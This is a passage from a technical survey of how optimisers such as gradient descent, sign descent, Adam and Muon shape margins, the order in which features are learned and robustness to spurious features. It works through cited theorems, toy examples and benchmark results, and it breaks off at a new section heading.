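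Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam instead reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin in linear logistic regression. Their theorem covers full-batch Adam with a decaying learning rate and without the small constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended this to several classes, where the weights form a matrix. They showed that sign descent and Adam maximise the margin measured by the largest entry of that matrix, while spectral descent maximises the spectral-norm margin. Spectral descent is full-batch Muon with exact singular directions and no momentum.

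These limits can lead to opposite decisions. If the only training example is (2, 1) with label +1, GD's weights grow along (2, 1) and sign descent's grow along (1, 1). For the new input (−3, 4), the GD classifier gives a negative score and the sign descent classifier gives a positive one.

### Stabilising constants

Adam and Muon both include a tiny constant that the simplest theorems leave out. The constant makes no difference at first, but as a classifier's loss approaches zero, the gradients become smaller than the constant and the optimiser starts to behave like GD.

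Fan and colleagues saw this happen with Adam. The weights first moved towards the largest ℓ∞-type margin and later shifted towards the Euclidean one. They consider the second phase unrealistic for the small constants in common use, such as PyTorch's default of 10⁻⁸, because it would take far too long to reach.

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu proved that Muon, using the usual polynomial with a positive constant, leads to the same limit as GD, the largest margin in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The polynomial is almost a straight line near zero, so for very small gradients it multiplies every singular value by about the same factor and no longer equalises them. The remaining deviations from GD add up to a finite amount while the weights grow without bound, so the deviations do not affect the final direction.

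Few runs at Muon's default settings get near this limit. Five applications of the polynomial multiply a very small singular value by about 485, and the default constant is 10⁻⁷, so the update is close to a GD step only when the gradient's norm is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem shows that practical Muon does not maximise the spectral margin in the long run, but it is no reason to expect Muon and GD to produce similar models when training stops at an ordinary loss. It also covers only full-batch training of linear classifiers. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu restored the spectral limit with a different polynomial by applying it more and more often as training went on.

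### What mini-batches change

Small batches matter more in practice, particularly for Adam. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) analysed Adam with one example per step and found that its limit depends on the data.

This happens because Adam's denominator depends on the batch size. With full batches, Adam divides by the size of the average gradient. With single examples, the denominator comes from an average of the squared gradients of individual examples, which do not cancel when the gradients have opposite signs. Suppose that within each example all the features have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). Each example then adds the same amount to every weight's denominator, so Adam divides all the weights' steps by the same number and no longer scales each weight separately. For data of this kind, Baek and colleagues proved that single-example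 Adam converges to GD's Euclidean margin, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays suitably. Full-batch Adam on the same data reaches the ℓ∞ margin.

On another dataset, with four examples that each had one dominant feature, single-example Adam still reached the ℓ∞ margin. On ten random points in fifty dimensions, it reached neither margin. Baek and colleagues could predict the direction it converged to instead by solving an optimisation problem whose norm depends on the data. However, this part of their theory assumes an extremely long memory for the squared gradients and a batch size of one, and they give only a preliminary analysis of the larger batches that developers normally use. The claim that Adam prefers the ℓ∞ margin therefore applies to full-batch training.

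Sign descent with single-example steps can also fail to classify the training data correctly. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives a case with two examples. After flipping the features of the second example so that both labels are +1, the inputs are (1, −ε) and (−ε, 1), where ε is between 0 and 1. Weights of (1, 1) classify both correctly. But the signs of the two inputs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are opposites, so single-example steps only move the weights back and forth along one line. No point on that line classifies both examples correctly, whatever the step sizes.

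Momentum fixes this by averaging the gradients of several batches before the optimiser takes their signs. Li and colleagues proved that, with enough momentum, mini-batch versions of sign descent, normalised GD and Muon approach nearly the same margin as their full-batch versions. With ten batches per epoch, their guarantee requires each momentum average to keep at least 99.9% of its previous value at every step, and the requirement tightens roughly with the cube of the number of batches. Normalised GD needed only 99% in their ten-batch experiment, so the bound is conservative. Baek and colleagues found that sign descent with momentum of 99% kept its ℓ∞ limit at every batch size they tried, including a batch size of one, on the same random data where Adam lost it.

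In a linear classifier with a row of weights for each class, momentum also lets Muon differ from SGD at a batch size of one. The gradient from a single example is a matrix with only one non-zero singular value, so there is nothing to equalise. Li and colleagues point out that single-example Muon without momentum is therefore identical to SGD with steps of fixed length. With momentum, the running average combines gradients from several examples and generally has more than one non-zero singular value, which Muon then equalises.

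### Diagonal linear networks

Even plain GD can reach different solutions at different step sizes if the model expresses each weight through several parameters. The simplest example is a diagonal linear network, which writes each weight as

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

and trains u and v. The model can represent exactly the same predictions as a linear one, but it is no longer linear in its parameters. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ, a GD step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ. Large parameters therefore grow faster than small ones, which favours solutions that rely on a few features.

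In the one-point example, suppose the loss is ½(w·x − 1)² and every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at 0.1, so both weights start at zero. With tiny steps, GD ends near (0.467, 0.067), close to coordinate descent's (0.5, 0). If the parameters start at 1, GD ends near (0.400, 0.199), almost the same point it reaches in the ordinary linear model. Increasing the starting scale therefore moves the solution from near the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm toward the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

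The product uᵢvᵢ explains the role of the step size. Each step multiplies it by

1 − 4η²gᵢ²

With tiny steps, the product hardly changes during training, and its starting value determines the solution. Larger steps shrink it, especially for the weights with the steepest slopes, which reduces those weights' head start. At a learning rate of 0.2, starting from 0.1, GD ends near (0.457, 0.085) and predicts 0.26 for (0, 3) instead of 0.20. The difference is modest, but it remains at zero loss, whereas in the ordinary linear model the step size cannot change which zero-loss solution GD reaches.

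The same formula shows how SGD differs from GD. Suppose two examples give equal and opposite slopes for a weight. In a full-batch step the slopes cancel, so gᵢ is zero and the product stays the same. In two single-example steps, gᵢ is positive in one and negative in the other, and both steps shrink the product because the formula squares gᵢ. SGD therefore ends with different products from GD and, in general, different weights. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, credit Pesme and colleagues with showing in 2021 that sampling noise changes the implicit bias of these networks. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut's analysis covers deeper versions.

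The effect of depth also depends on the update rule. Jacobs and Burkholz studied a noisy, simplified form of Muon on diagonal networks that start very close to zero. For a network with L layers, it favours solutions with a small sum of |wᵢ|^(1 + 1/L), whereas GD with tiny steps favours a small sum of |wᵢ| at any depth. With two layers the power is 1.5, between 1 for the ℓ1 norm and 2 for the Euclidean norm. An optimiser's bias in one architecture therefore does not reliably predict its bias in another.

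### A norm that does not suit the attack

A poorly matched norm can make a model less robust to adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input in order to change the model's output. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the output of a linear model can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A model that resists this attack therefore needs a small ℓ1 norm, which coordinate descent tends to produce. Although researchers call this an ℓ∞ attack, sign descent, the ℓ∞ optimiser, is poorly suited to training models that resist it.

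Suppose the only training input has one feature equal to 10 and a hundred features equal to 1, with label 1. GD spreads weights that sum to 0.55 across all 101 features. Coordinate descent puts a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and ignores the rest. Both solutions predict 1. An attacker who can change each feature by 2 can lower GD's output to −0.1, which flips its sign, but can lower coordinate descent's output only to 0.8.

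*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) concludes that a suitable optimiser can guarantee an overparameterised linear model's robustness to attacks on its training examples, without training on attacked inputs. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, asked how well robustness carries over to new examples when developers do train on attacked inputs. They proved that the optimiser's bias remains under this training. Steepest descent with infinitesimal steps finds the classifier that classifies every attacked training example correctly with the smallest norm, measured by the norm that defines the optimiser.

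The resulting loss of robustness can grow with the number of features. Suppose each input has d features, and both the inputs and the correct weights have only k sizeable entries. In the error bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε adds a term proportional to εk for a classifier with a small ℓ1 norm and to ε√(kd) for one with a small Euclidean norm. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, these are 10ε and about 316ε. Without an attack, the two bounds are similar. The bounds are only upper limits on the error, but simulations with 512 features showed the same pattern. GD, coordinate descent and GD on a diagonal network generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In training against ℓ∞ attacks, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data was larger for GD than for the other two.

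Coordinate descent is not always the better choice. If the correct weights are spread over many features and only a few features are sizeable in each input, the bounds favour the Euclidean norm even under an ℓ∞ attack. Choosing an optimiser for robustness therefore requires knowing both the attack and the structure of the data. In deep image classifiers, Tsilivis and colleagues found evidence that the choice of algorithm affected robustness more as attacks became larger.

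### How far the margin theorems reach

The margin theorems describe the limit of infinite training, which GD approaches extremely slowly. Its gap to the maximum margin shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving the gap means squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Fan and colleagues proved faster rates for the other methods with suitable learning-rate schedules, at least 1/√t for sign and spectral descent and 1/t^(1/3) for Adam. Halving those bounds takes four and eight times as many steps, respectively. A GD classifier may therefore be far from its limiting boundary when training ends, while one trained with sign descent is closer to its own. Part of any difference between the two classifiers could come from how close each is to its limit.

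The theorems also require training data that the model can classify perfectly. Language-model pretraining doesn't meet this condition, because the same text can continue in several ways, so the loss has a floor above zero. Fine-tuning on a small dataset comes closer, but developers rarely run it long enough to approach the limit. Weight decay also changes the problem, because it stops the weights from growing without bound.

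The results are weaker for nonlinear networks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends them to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Steepest descent still tends to increase the margin, measured in the norm that defines the method, but the theorem guarantees only that it approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a maximum. A network can have many such points, some with much smaller margins than others, so the starting weights and the path of training can determine which one a run approaches.

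*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds that these results do not describe which features a network has learned or how complicated its decision boundary is. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains how a large margin can guarantee good generalisation, but the standard guarantees apply to new inputs from the training distribution. Under a distribution shift, a classifier can have a large margin and still rely on a spurious feature. Vasudeva and colleagues report that networks trained with Adam relied on such features less than those trained with SGD on several benchmarks, a difference that the margin theorems neither predict nor rule out.

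## The order in which optimisers learn features

The margin theorems describe the limit of training, but what a network has learned when a run stops depends partly on the order in which it learns features. Gradient descent on a multi-layer network tends to learn strong features before weak ones. This is one source of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn a simple or dominant feature first and to rely on it. Full-batch Muon removes most of this ordering, and small batches bring some of it back.

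### Two layers and two features

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix U and the result by a matrix V. Its output VUx is linear in the input but not in the weights, because each entry of VU is a sum of products of weights. If the entries of x are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, where y is the desired output, contains everything the network has to learn. The singular value decomposition of this average splits the task into separate features, each linking one input direction to one output direction. A feature's singular value λ measures how strongly it appears in the data, and the matching singular value θ of VU measures how much of it the network has learned. The network has fully learned the feature when θ equals λ.

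For gradient flow, Jacobs and Burkholz restate a result that Saxe and colleagues published in 2014. Up to a change in the unit of time, each feature follows

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ)

The result assumes that the layers' singular directions match those of the data and that the two layers contribute equally to each feature. Gradient descent from small random weights produces this alignment before the loss has fallen much.

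The factor θ creates the order. In a single-layer model the equation would be dθ/dt = λ − θ, and every feature would reach half its target at about the same time, because inputs of this kind give the loss equal curvature in every direction. With two layers, the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other. A feature that is weak in both layers therefore grows slowly at first, at an exponential rate set by λ. The full solution is

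θ(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt))

where θ₀ is the starting value.

Suppose a strong feature has λ = 4, a weak one has λ = 1, and both start at 0.0001. The strong feature reaches half its target at time 2.6 and the weak one at time 9.2. At time 5, the network has learned the strong feature almost completely (θ = 4.00) and the weak one hardly at all (θ = 0.015). The network is then close to a saddle point, where the gradient is nearly zero but the loss can still fall, so the loss plateaus until the weak feature starts to grow.

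### Equal growth under spectral descent

Spectral descent orthogonalises each layer's gradient, which makes its singular values equal, so every feature grows at the same constant speed in each layer until it reaches its target. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show that θ grows as t² from a very small start, so the time to learn a feature is proportional to √λ. In the example, the strong feature takes twice as long as the weak one because it has further to grow.

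The difference is clearest at equal training loss, which here is ½(4 − θ₁)² + ½(1 − θ₂)². When the loss has fallen from 8.5 to about 0.49, gradient flow has learned strengths of θ₁ = 4.00 and θ₂ = 0.01, whereas full-batch spectral descent has learned θ₁ = 3.01 and θ₂ = 1.00. If a prediction on new inputs depends mainly on the weak feature, the two networks will give very different answers.

Both networks end at (4, 1) if training continues, so in this example the order of learning, like leftover error, matters only if training stops early. A lasting difference requires a task that the network can solve in more than one way.

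*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025), the source of the equal-rate result, also covers deeper linear networks. Under spectral descent, extra layers bring the finishing times of strong and weak features closer together. With strengths of 4 and 1, the strong feature takes four times as long to finish as the weak one in a single-layer model, twice as long with two layers and about 1.4 times as long with four.

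Constant speed becomes a problem near the solution. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) point out in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* that the steps do not shrink with the error, so with a fixed learning rate the strengths oscillate around their targets indefinitely. Lowering the learning rate fixes this. Dragutinović and colleagues saw similar oscillations after the network had learned the weaker features, because orthogonalisation turns even a tiny error into a full-sized step. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) raises the same concern about the later stages of ordinary training, when the small singular values of an update may be mostly noise.

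### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this account also describes a nonlinear network. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and added to each image one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit. The network could classify every training image by the digit's shape or by the pixel. At test time, some images lacked the added pixel, and others had the pixel for a different digit.

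With SGD, accuracy on ordinary test images and on images without the pixel rose together for a long time, so the network was relying mainly on shape. With Muon, the two accuracies diverged earlier. On the conflicting images, the final SGD network's predictions matched the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon network's matched the pixel more often. Both networks had learned both features, since a linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover either one perfectly. The networks differed in how much weight their outputs gave each feature.

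Which optimiser did better depended on the brightness of the pixel. When the pixel was dim, shape was the dominant feature and SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, but when it was bright enough, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. The same reversal appeared on the conflicting images when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. The architecture and task were the same in every case, so neither optimiser is better at avoiding spurious features in general.

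This is good evidence that the data can reverse the ranking of two optimisers, but it supports the singular-value explanation less directly. Dragutinović and colleagues assumed that feature strengths grow as in the linear theory, rather than measuring them. They converted these strengths into predicted reliance with a simple formula and found that the predicted curves resembled the measured ones. The linear theory also predicts that the two optimisers end at the same place, but the SGD network's preference for shape was still stable after 100 epochs. This early preference may persist because the cross-entropy loss has little gradient left once the network classifies the training images confidently.

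The comparison of optimisers has other weaknesses. It uses each run's peak accuracy on images without the pixel, but a developer who did not know about the spurious feature would not have such images to help decide when to stop training. It also does not compare the runs at equal training loss. Muon had a weight decay of 0.1, so the update rule may not have been the only difference.

### Learning a shared rule

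In a second experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used a task with many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, only one of which generalises. The network is linear and has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four vectors, and the network must map each number to the same output vector whatever the source and destination. Each source has its own encoder and each destination its own decoder, but they all share one hidden layer.

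Training covered 14 of the 49 source–destination pairs, with each source connected to two destinations. The network could learn one common representation of the four numbers, which would work for all 49 pairs, or memorise the 14 pairs separately. The hidden layer, a 64 × 64 matrix, was large enough for either.

SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the other 35 pairs, but the spectral-descent network did not. The SGD network's hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, the minimum for the task, while the spectral-descent network's had a much higher effective rank. The two optimisers had found different solutions, and leftover error cannot explain the difference because both training losses had converged.

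This happens because the two types of solution grow at different rates. A representation shared by many pairs receives a gradient from all of them, whereas a memorised pair receives a gradient only from its own examples. Under gradient descent, early growth is exponential at a rate that increases with the number of pairs, so the shared representation becomes much larger than the memorised ones. Orthogonalisation removes the advantage of a larger gradient, so the outcome depends on other factors, such as the initial weights.

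The third experiment used a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention layers contain several "heads", each of which learns its own rule for combining information from earlier in a sequence. For a simplified linear form of attention, Dragutinović and colleagues proved that gradient flow learns one head at a time, while spectral descent learns them all at once. In a simulation where the task needed only two of 20 heads, gradient descent activated two and Muon activated all 20.

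One experiment tested whether this affects generalisation by training a two-layer transformer to continue sequences around a circle of eight numbers. Each sequence moves by a fixed skip, so a skip of 3 starting from 1 gives 1, 4, 7, 2. The training sequences had skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences had a skip of −2. The network trained with SGD predicted the test sequences almost as well as those with a skip of 2, but the one trained with Muon predicted them poorly. The same happened with −1 held out instead of −2, and with three or four attention heads per layer instead of two.

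Several changes to the experiment removed SGD's advantage. Neither network learned the unseen skip with cross-entropy in place of squared error, with layer normalisation, or with the fully connected layers that normally follow attention. SGD also struggled when each head had rank 8 or 4 instead of 12. Language models normally use cross-entropy, some form of normalisation and fully connected layers, so this experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to help them find shared rules.

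Adam and AdamW (Adam with a modified form of weight decay) also failed the original transformer test, so the failure is not specific to orthogonalisation. Neither more weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped Muon. Activating the weights gradually, one head at a time, helped AdamW learn the unseen skip, though the result varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that the order in which parts of the network begin to learn matters, but the evidence comes from one successful setting in a very small model.

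### What noise does to Muon

The theory of equal growth assumes that every step uses the full dataset. Jacobs and Burkholz studied the case where random sampling makes the gradient noisy. For a feature that the network has not yet fully learned, noiseless spectral descent always takes a full step upwards. With enough noise, the step sometimes goes the wrong way, more often when the gap λ − θ is small, so the average step again depends on the size of the gap.

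In the two-feature example, the initial gaps are about 4 and 1. If the noise on each is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the step goes upwards about 65.5% of the time for the strong feature and 54% of the time for the weak one. The average steps are then 0.31 and 0.08 of a full step, almost the same 4:1 ratio as the gaps. Without noise, both features would move a full step each time.

For a two-layer linear network, the general formula is

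dθ/dt = √θ erf((λ − θ) / √(2σ² × loss))

where σ sets the strength of the noise and erf is the error function, which is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. When the noise is large, the formula simplifies, after another change in the unit of time, to

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ)

This differs from gradient flow only in having √θ in place of θ.

The derivation keeps the earlier assumptions about uncorrelated inputs and aligned, balanced layers. It also assumes infinitesimal steps, no momentum, and Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, with variance proportional to the loss. Because the variance is proportional to the loss, the noise shrinks along with the gaps, and the approximation holds throughout training. Jacobs and Burkholz show that other symmetric noise distributions, including some with infinite variance, have the same effect.

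Changing θ to √θ greatly affects how far the weak feature has progressed when the strong one reaches 95% of its target. The following table gives this progress for the two-feature example, calculated from the equations with both features again starting at 0.0001.

| Procedure | Layers | Weak feature, share of its target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2 | 0.3% |
| Spectral descent with large noise | 2 | 64% |
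| Spectral descent with large noise | 20 | 0.7% |
| Spectral descent without noise | 2 | 100% |

With two layers, noise restores the order only weakly. With L layers, the factor becomes θ^(1 − 1/L), which approaches the θ of two-layer gradient flow as L grows. The separation is therefore much stronger in a deep linear network. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that the two-layer formula does not reproduce the long delays they saw in their experiments, and suggest that real sampling noise, which is concentrated in a few directions, may explain them.

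Those experiments trained two 10 × 10 matrices to reproduce a target with five features. Muon learned the features together with full batches and one after another with a batch size of one. The single-example run is a less demanding test of the theory than it seems, because Muon without momentum is then just SGD with fixed-length steps in each layer. A further run with momentum also showed sequential learning, and it is better evidence because Muon had several singular values to equalise.

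Noise can also change the final solution. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal linear network on a regression problem with 40 examples and 100 weights, only five of which should be non-zero. Full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but spread the weights widely. Single-example batches and full batches with artificial noise both recovered the five correct weights. With two layers, noise improved the solution but did not fully recover the correct weights.

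### Similar average steps, different training

*When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also proved that when equally strong noise in every direction dominates the gradient, the average step of momentum-free Muon is approximately a multiple of the true gradient. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) proved a similar result and stressed that it does not turn Muon into SGD. Muon's individual steps still vary more than those of a version of SGD with the same average step. For square matrices, orthogonalisation adds roughly 40–57% to the variance of a single step. Over many steps, momentum reduces but does not eliminate this excess, which falls to about 8% for a 64 × 64 matrix at a momentum of 0.95.

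Real sampling noise is not equally strong in every direction, and Chen and colleagues show that this changes the result. In their model, a network memorises associations that appear with different frequencies. If a batch does not contain a particular association, momentum-free Muon does not update it at all. With two associations, the rarer of which has frequency p, both grow at the same long-run rate only if the batch size exceeds

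log 2 / (−log(1 − p))

which is about 0.69/p when p is small. If the rare association makes up 1% of the data, the threshold is 69 examples. With batches of ten, the frequent association grows about nine times as fast as the rare one. For an association that makes up one example in 1,000, the threshold is about 693.

Momentum complicates the effect of batch size because it averages the noise over many batches. Chen and colleagues calculate that a momentum of 0.95 reduces the noise as much as a batch 39 times larger would, provided the weights hardly change over those batches. Muon's input may therefore be much less noisy than a small batch size suggests. Early in a run, gradients can also be large compared with the noise, so Muon equalises real features, whereas near a minimum the noise can dominate.

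### Batch size and effective rank in larger models

Jacobs and Burkholz looked for the effect in practical models by measuring the effective rank of their weight matrices. Effective rank describes how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over its singular directions. It is 1 if only one singular value is non-zero, and n if n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. If small batches make Muon learn features in sequence, they should lower the effective rank.

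Researchers trained DeiT-small, a transformer-based image classifier, on ImageNet with total batch sizes from 256 to 6,144. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at all three learning rates. In the matrices that determine what each attention head responds to, the effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest. Larger batches also tended to reduce accuracy. The two largest batch sizes had only one run each, but smaller image datasets showed similar trends.

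The effect was far smaller in a Llama-type language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens with three seeds per setting. Raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 increased the total effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate, from about 42,928 to 43,182, and by 0.3% when the learning rate was raised in proportion to the batch size. Both increases are well outside the variation between seeds but too small to suggest that the model had learned in a very different way. Next-token accuracy fell from 40.8% to 40.2% at the fixed learning rate and did not change with the scaled one.

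These experiments do not isolate noise as the cause, because for a fixed number of tokens, a batch four times as large also means a quarter as many steps. The effect of scaling the learning rate suggests that the number of steps matters. *Spectral Lens* (2026) found that batch size also changes the geometry of a model's internal representations under Adam, though less strongly than under Muon, so orthogonalisation is not the only possible cause. Effective rank measures only the final weights, so it does not show the order in which the model learned its features.

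A low effective rank isn't always desirable. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal representations of Muon-trained models had a higher effective rank than those of Adam-trained ones. The Muon models also coped better with corrupted images and text and adapted better to new tasks. In the routing task, by contrast, a high effective rank was a sign of memorisation, so whether extra directions help depends on what the network uses them for.

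### When learning the dominant feature first helps

Learning the dominant feature first helps when that feature still works on new inputs. This was true of the digits with a dim pixel and of the routing task, where the general rule received the strongest gradient because every training pair supported it. A network that learned everything at once gave more weight to the pixel in the first case and to memorised pairs in the second.

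The same tendency is harmful when the dominant feature is spurious. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 99% of the training images. Colour accounted for the strongest components of the data and shape for weaker ones. With Muon, accuracy on digits with the opposite colours rose early in training. It took much longer to rise with sign descent and normalised gradient descent, both used with momentum.

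It can also be harmful when the weak features belong to rare cases. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that in a linear model with one rare class, gradient flow has a higher loss on that class than spectral descent, and that the gap grows at least linearly with time until spectral descent has fitted the class. The gap disappears if both run to convergence. In image datasets where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones, Muon was more accurate on the rare classes than the same two optimisers, particularly early in training. Its accuracy on the common classes was about the same as theirs. Small language models trained on children's stories also learned rare words faster with Muon than with SGD or Adam.

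Predicting which features a model will rely on therefore requires knowing the batch size, the momentum, the stopping point and the relative strength of the features in the data, as well as the optimiser. Suppose that a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and that certain words appear in most of the harmful examples. If those words are a stronger feature than the harm itself, learning the dominant feature first would favour a model that reacts to wording, and Muon with large batches might do better. If the harm is the stronger feature, Muon with large batches could do worse.

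Developers who know which cases are rare can also change the components' relative strengths directly. When Vasudeva and colleagues gave rare classes more weight in the loss, normalised gradient descent with momentum learned the strong and weak components more evenly. Switching to Muon without reweighting had a similar but weaker effect.

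## Tests of optimisers under distribution shift

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the optimiser changes a network's behaviour under distribution shift, in one case on the same dataset. In some, networks trained with Adam rely less on spurious features than those trained with SGD, while in others SGD produces the more robust models. The result depends partly on the kind of shift, and also on how well the researchers tuned each optimiser and whether the models they compared fitted the training data equally well.

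### A straight boundary and a bent one

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues start with a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are points in a plane that form three round clusters. One class has clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the other has a single cluster centred at (−0.375, 0). The best boundary is close to 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0, a line that bends around the single cluster. The vertical line x₁ = 0 also separates the classes, but less well.

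The network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron outputs w·x if it is positive and zero otherwise. A fixed output layer adds some of these outputs and subtracts others. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient flow turns every neuron's w towards the horizontal axis, so the network learns the vertical line. With sign descent, the w of each added neuron turns towards (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the boundary becomes 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified loss.

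The two clusters of the first class lie at opposite heights, so the vertical parts of their gradients partly cancel while the horizontal parts add up. GD mostly follows the larger, horizontal part, while sign descent moves equally far in both directions, however small the vertical part is. When the clusters shrink to points, GD's boundary also bends, but less than sign descent's.

If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1, the vertical line misclassifies about 0.62% of points and the sign-descent boundary about 0.07%. The best possible boundary misclassifies about 0.06%, so sign descent removes nearly all the avoidable error. In a simulation of this case, Adam was 0.55 percentage points more accurate than GD. With 5,000 training points and somewhat wider clusters, Adam's advantage was 0.32 points at similar training loss. Adam's boundary was less bent with batches of 50 than with full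 batches, consistent with Baek and colleagues' finding that small batches can weaken Adam's bias in linear models.

### Features inside the network

Three further tasks contain a simple spurious feature and a more complicated "core" feature that always predicts the label. In the first, a network distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2. Every 0 has a red patch in one corner, and every 1 or 2 has a green one. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network with each optimiser until the loss reached 0.005, then swapped the patch colours in the test images. Accuracy on the altered images was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

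The second task uses images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches it in 95% of training images. Vasudeva and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and digit the model handles worst. This accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD, so both networks failed badly when the digit and the vehicle disagreed.

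They then measured what the networks had learned by retraining only the last layer on data in which all combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.7% for the Adam network and 71.0% for the SGD network, so both had learned a lot about vehicles that their original outputs hardly used. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, the retrained accuracies were 71.4% for Adam and 60.4% for SGD, but the original ones were 0.2% and 0%, which shows that networks can differ greatly in their internal features and still behave almost identically.

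The third task has inputs of 50 values, each +1 or −1. The core feature depends on eight of them through the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₈, and the label is +1 when this sum is at least zero. A ninth value matches the label 90% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for each optimiser, averaged five seeds, and compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both reached. Test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD. The SGD result is about what a network would score by following the ninth value alone. After they retrained the last layer, the correlation with the core feature was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD.

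The patch and 50-value tasks compare networks at equal training loss, so a better overall fit cannot explain Adam's advantage there. In both tasks, however, the spurious feature is much simpler than the core one. Dragutinović and colleagues produced their reversal by changing the brightness of a pixel, which suggests that a different balance of features could favour SGD.

### Four standard benchmarks

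Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on four public datasets. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, it must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups.

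The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the spread over four or five runs. The large batches contained 512 or 1,024 examples, and the small ones contained 128 images or 32 texts.

| Dataset | SGD, large batches | Adam, large batches | SGD, small batches | Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4 ± 3.3 | 76.0 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 1.8 | 77.2 ± 8.2 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
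| MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 2.3 | 71.2 ± 2.7 | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 62.9 ± 1.2 | 66.3 ± 3.1 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Adam has the higher average in all eight comparisons, but the evidence from images is weak. If the spreads are standard deviations, the Waterbirds gap with large batches is about one standard error. The CelebA gap of 9.7 points is larger, but Adam's runs varied a lot and the gap almost disappears with small batches.

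The gaps are clearer for text, although training quality may explain some of them. On CivilComments with small batches, SGD's average accuracy was also 11 points lower than Adam's, so it had probably learned the task less well. On MultiNLI, average accuracy differed by less than two points, which makes the 13-point gap in worst-group accuracy better evidence that the optimiser matters. But SGD's score on MultiNLI was 11.5 points higher with large batches, where the researchers had tuned it more thoroughly. Batch size and tuning together therefore mattered about as much as the choice of optimiser.

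For large batches, Vasudeva and colleagues searched over learning rate, weight decay and momentum, and kept the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Developers can do this only if they already know the spurious feature and have labelled examples of it. The search also favoured much shorter running averages than Adam's defaults, which brings Adam closer to sign descent. The large-batch results are therefore better evidence about sign-like updates than about Adam at its usual settings. The paper reports fine-tuning to convergence on these benchmarks but does not describe matching the training losses.

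### Noise and small perturbations

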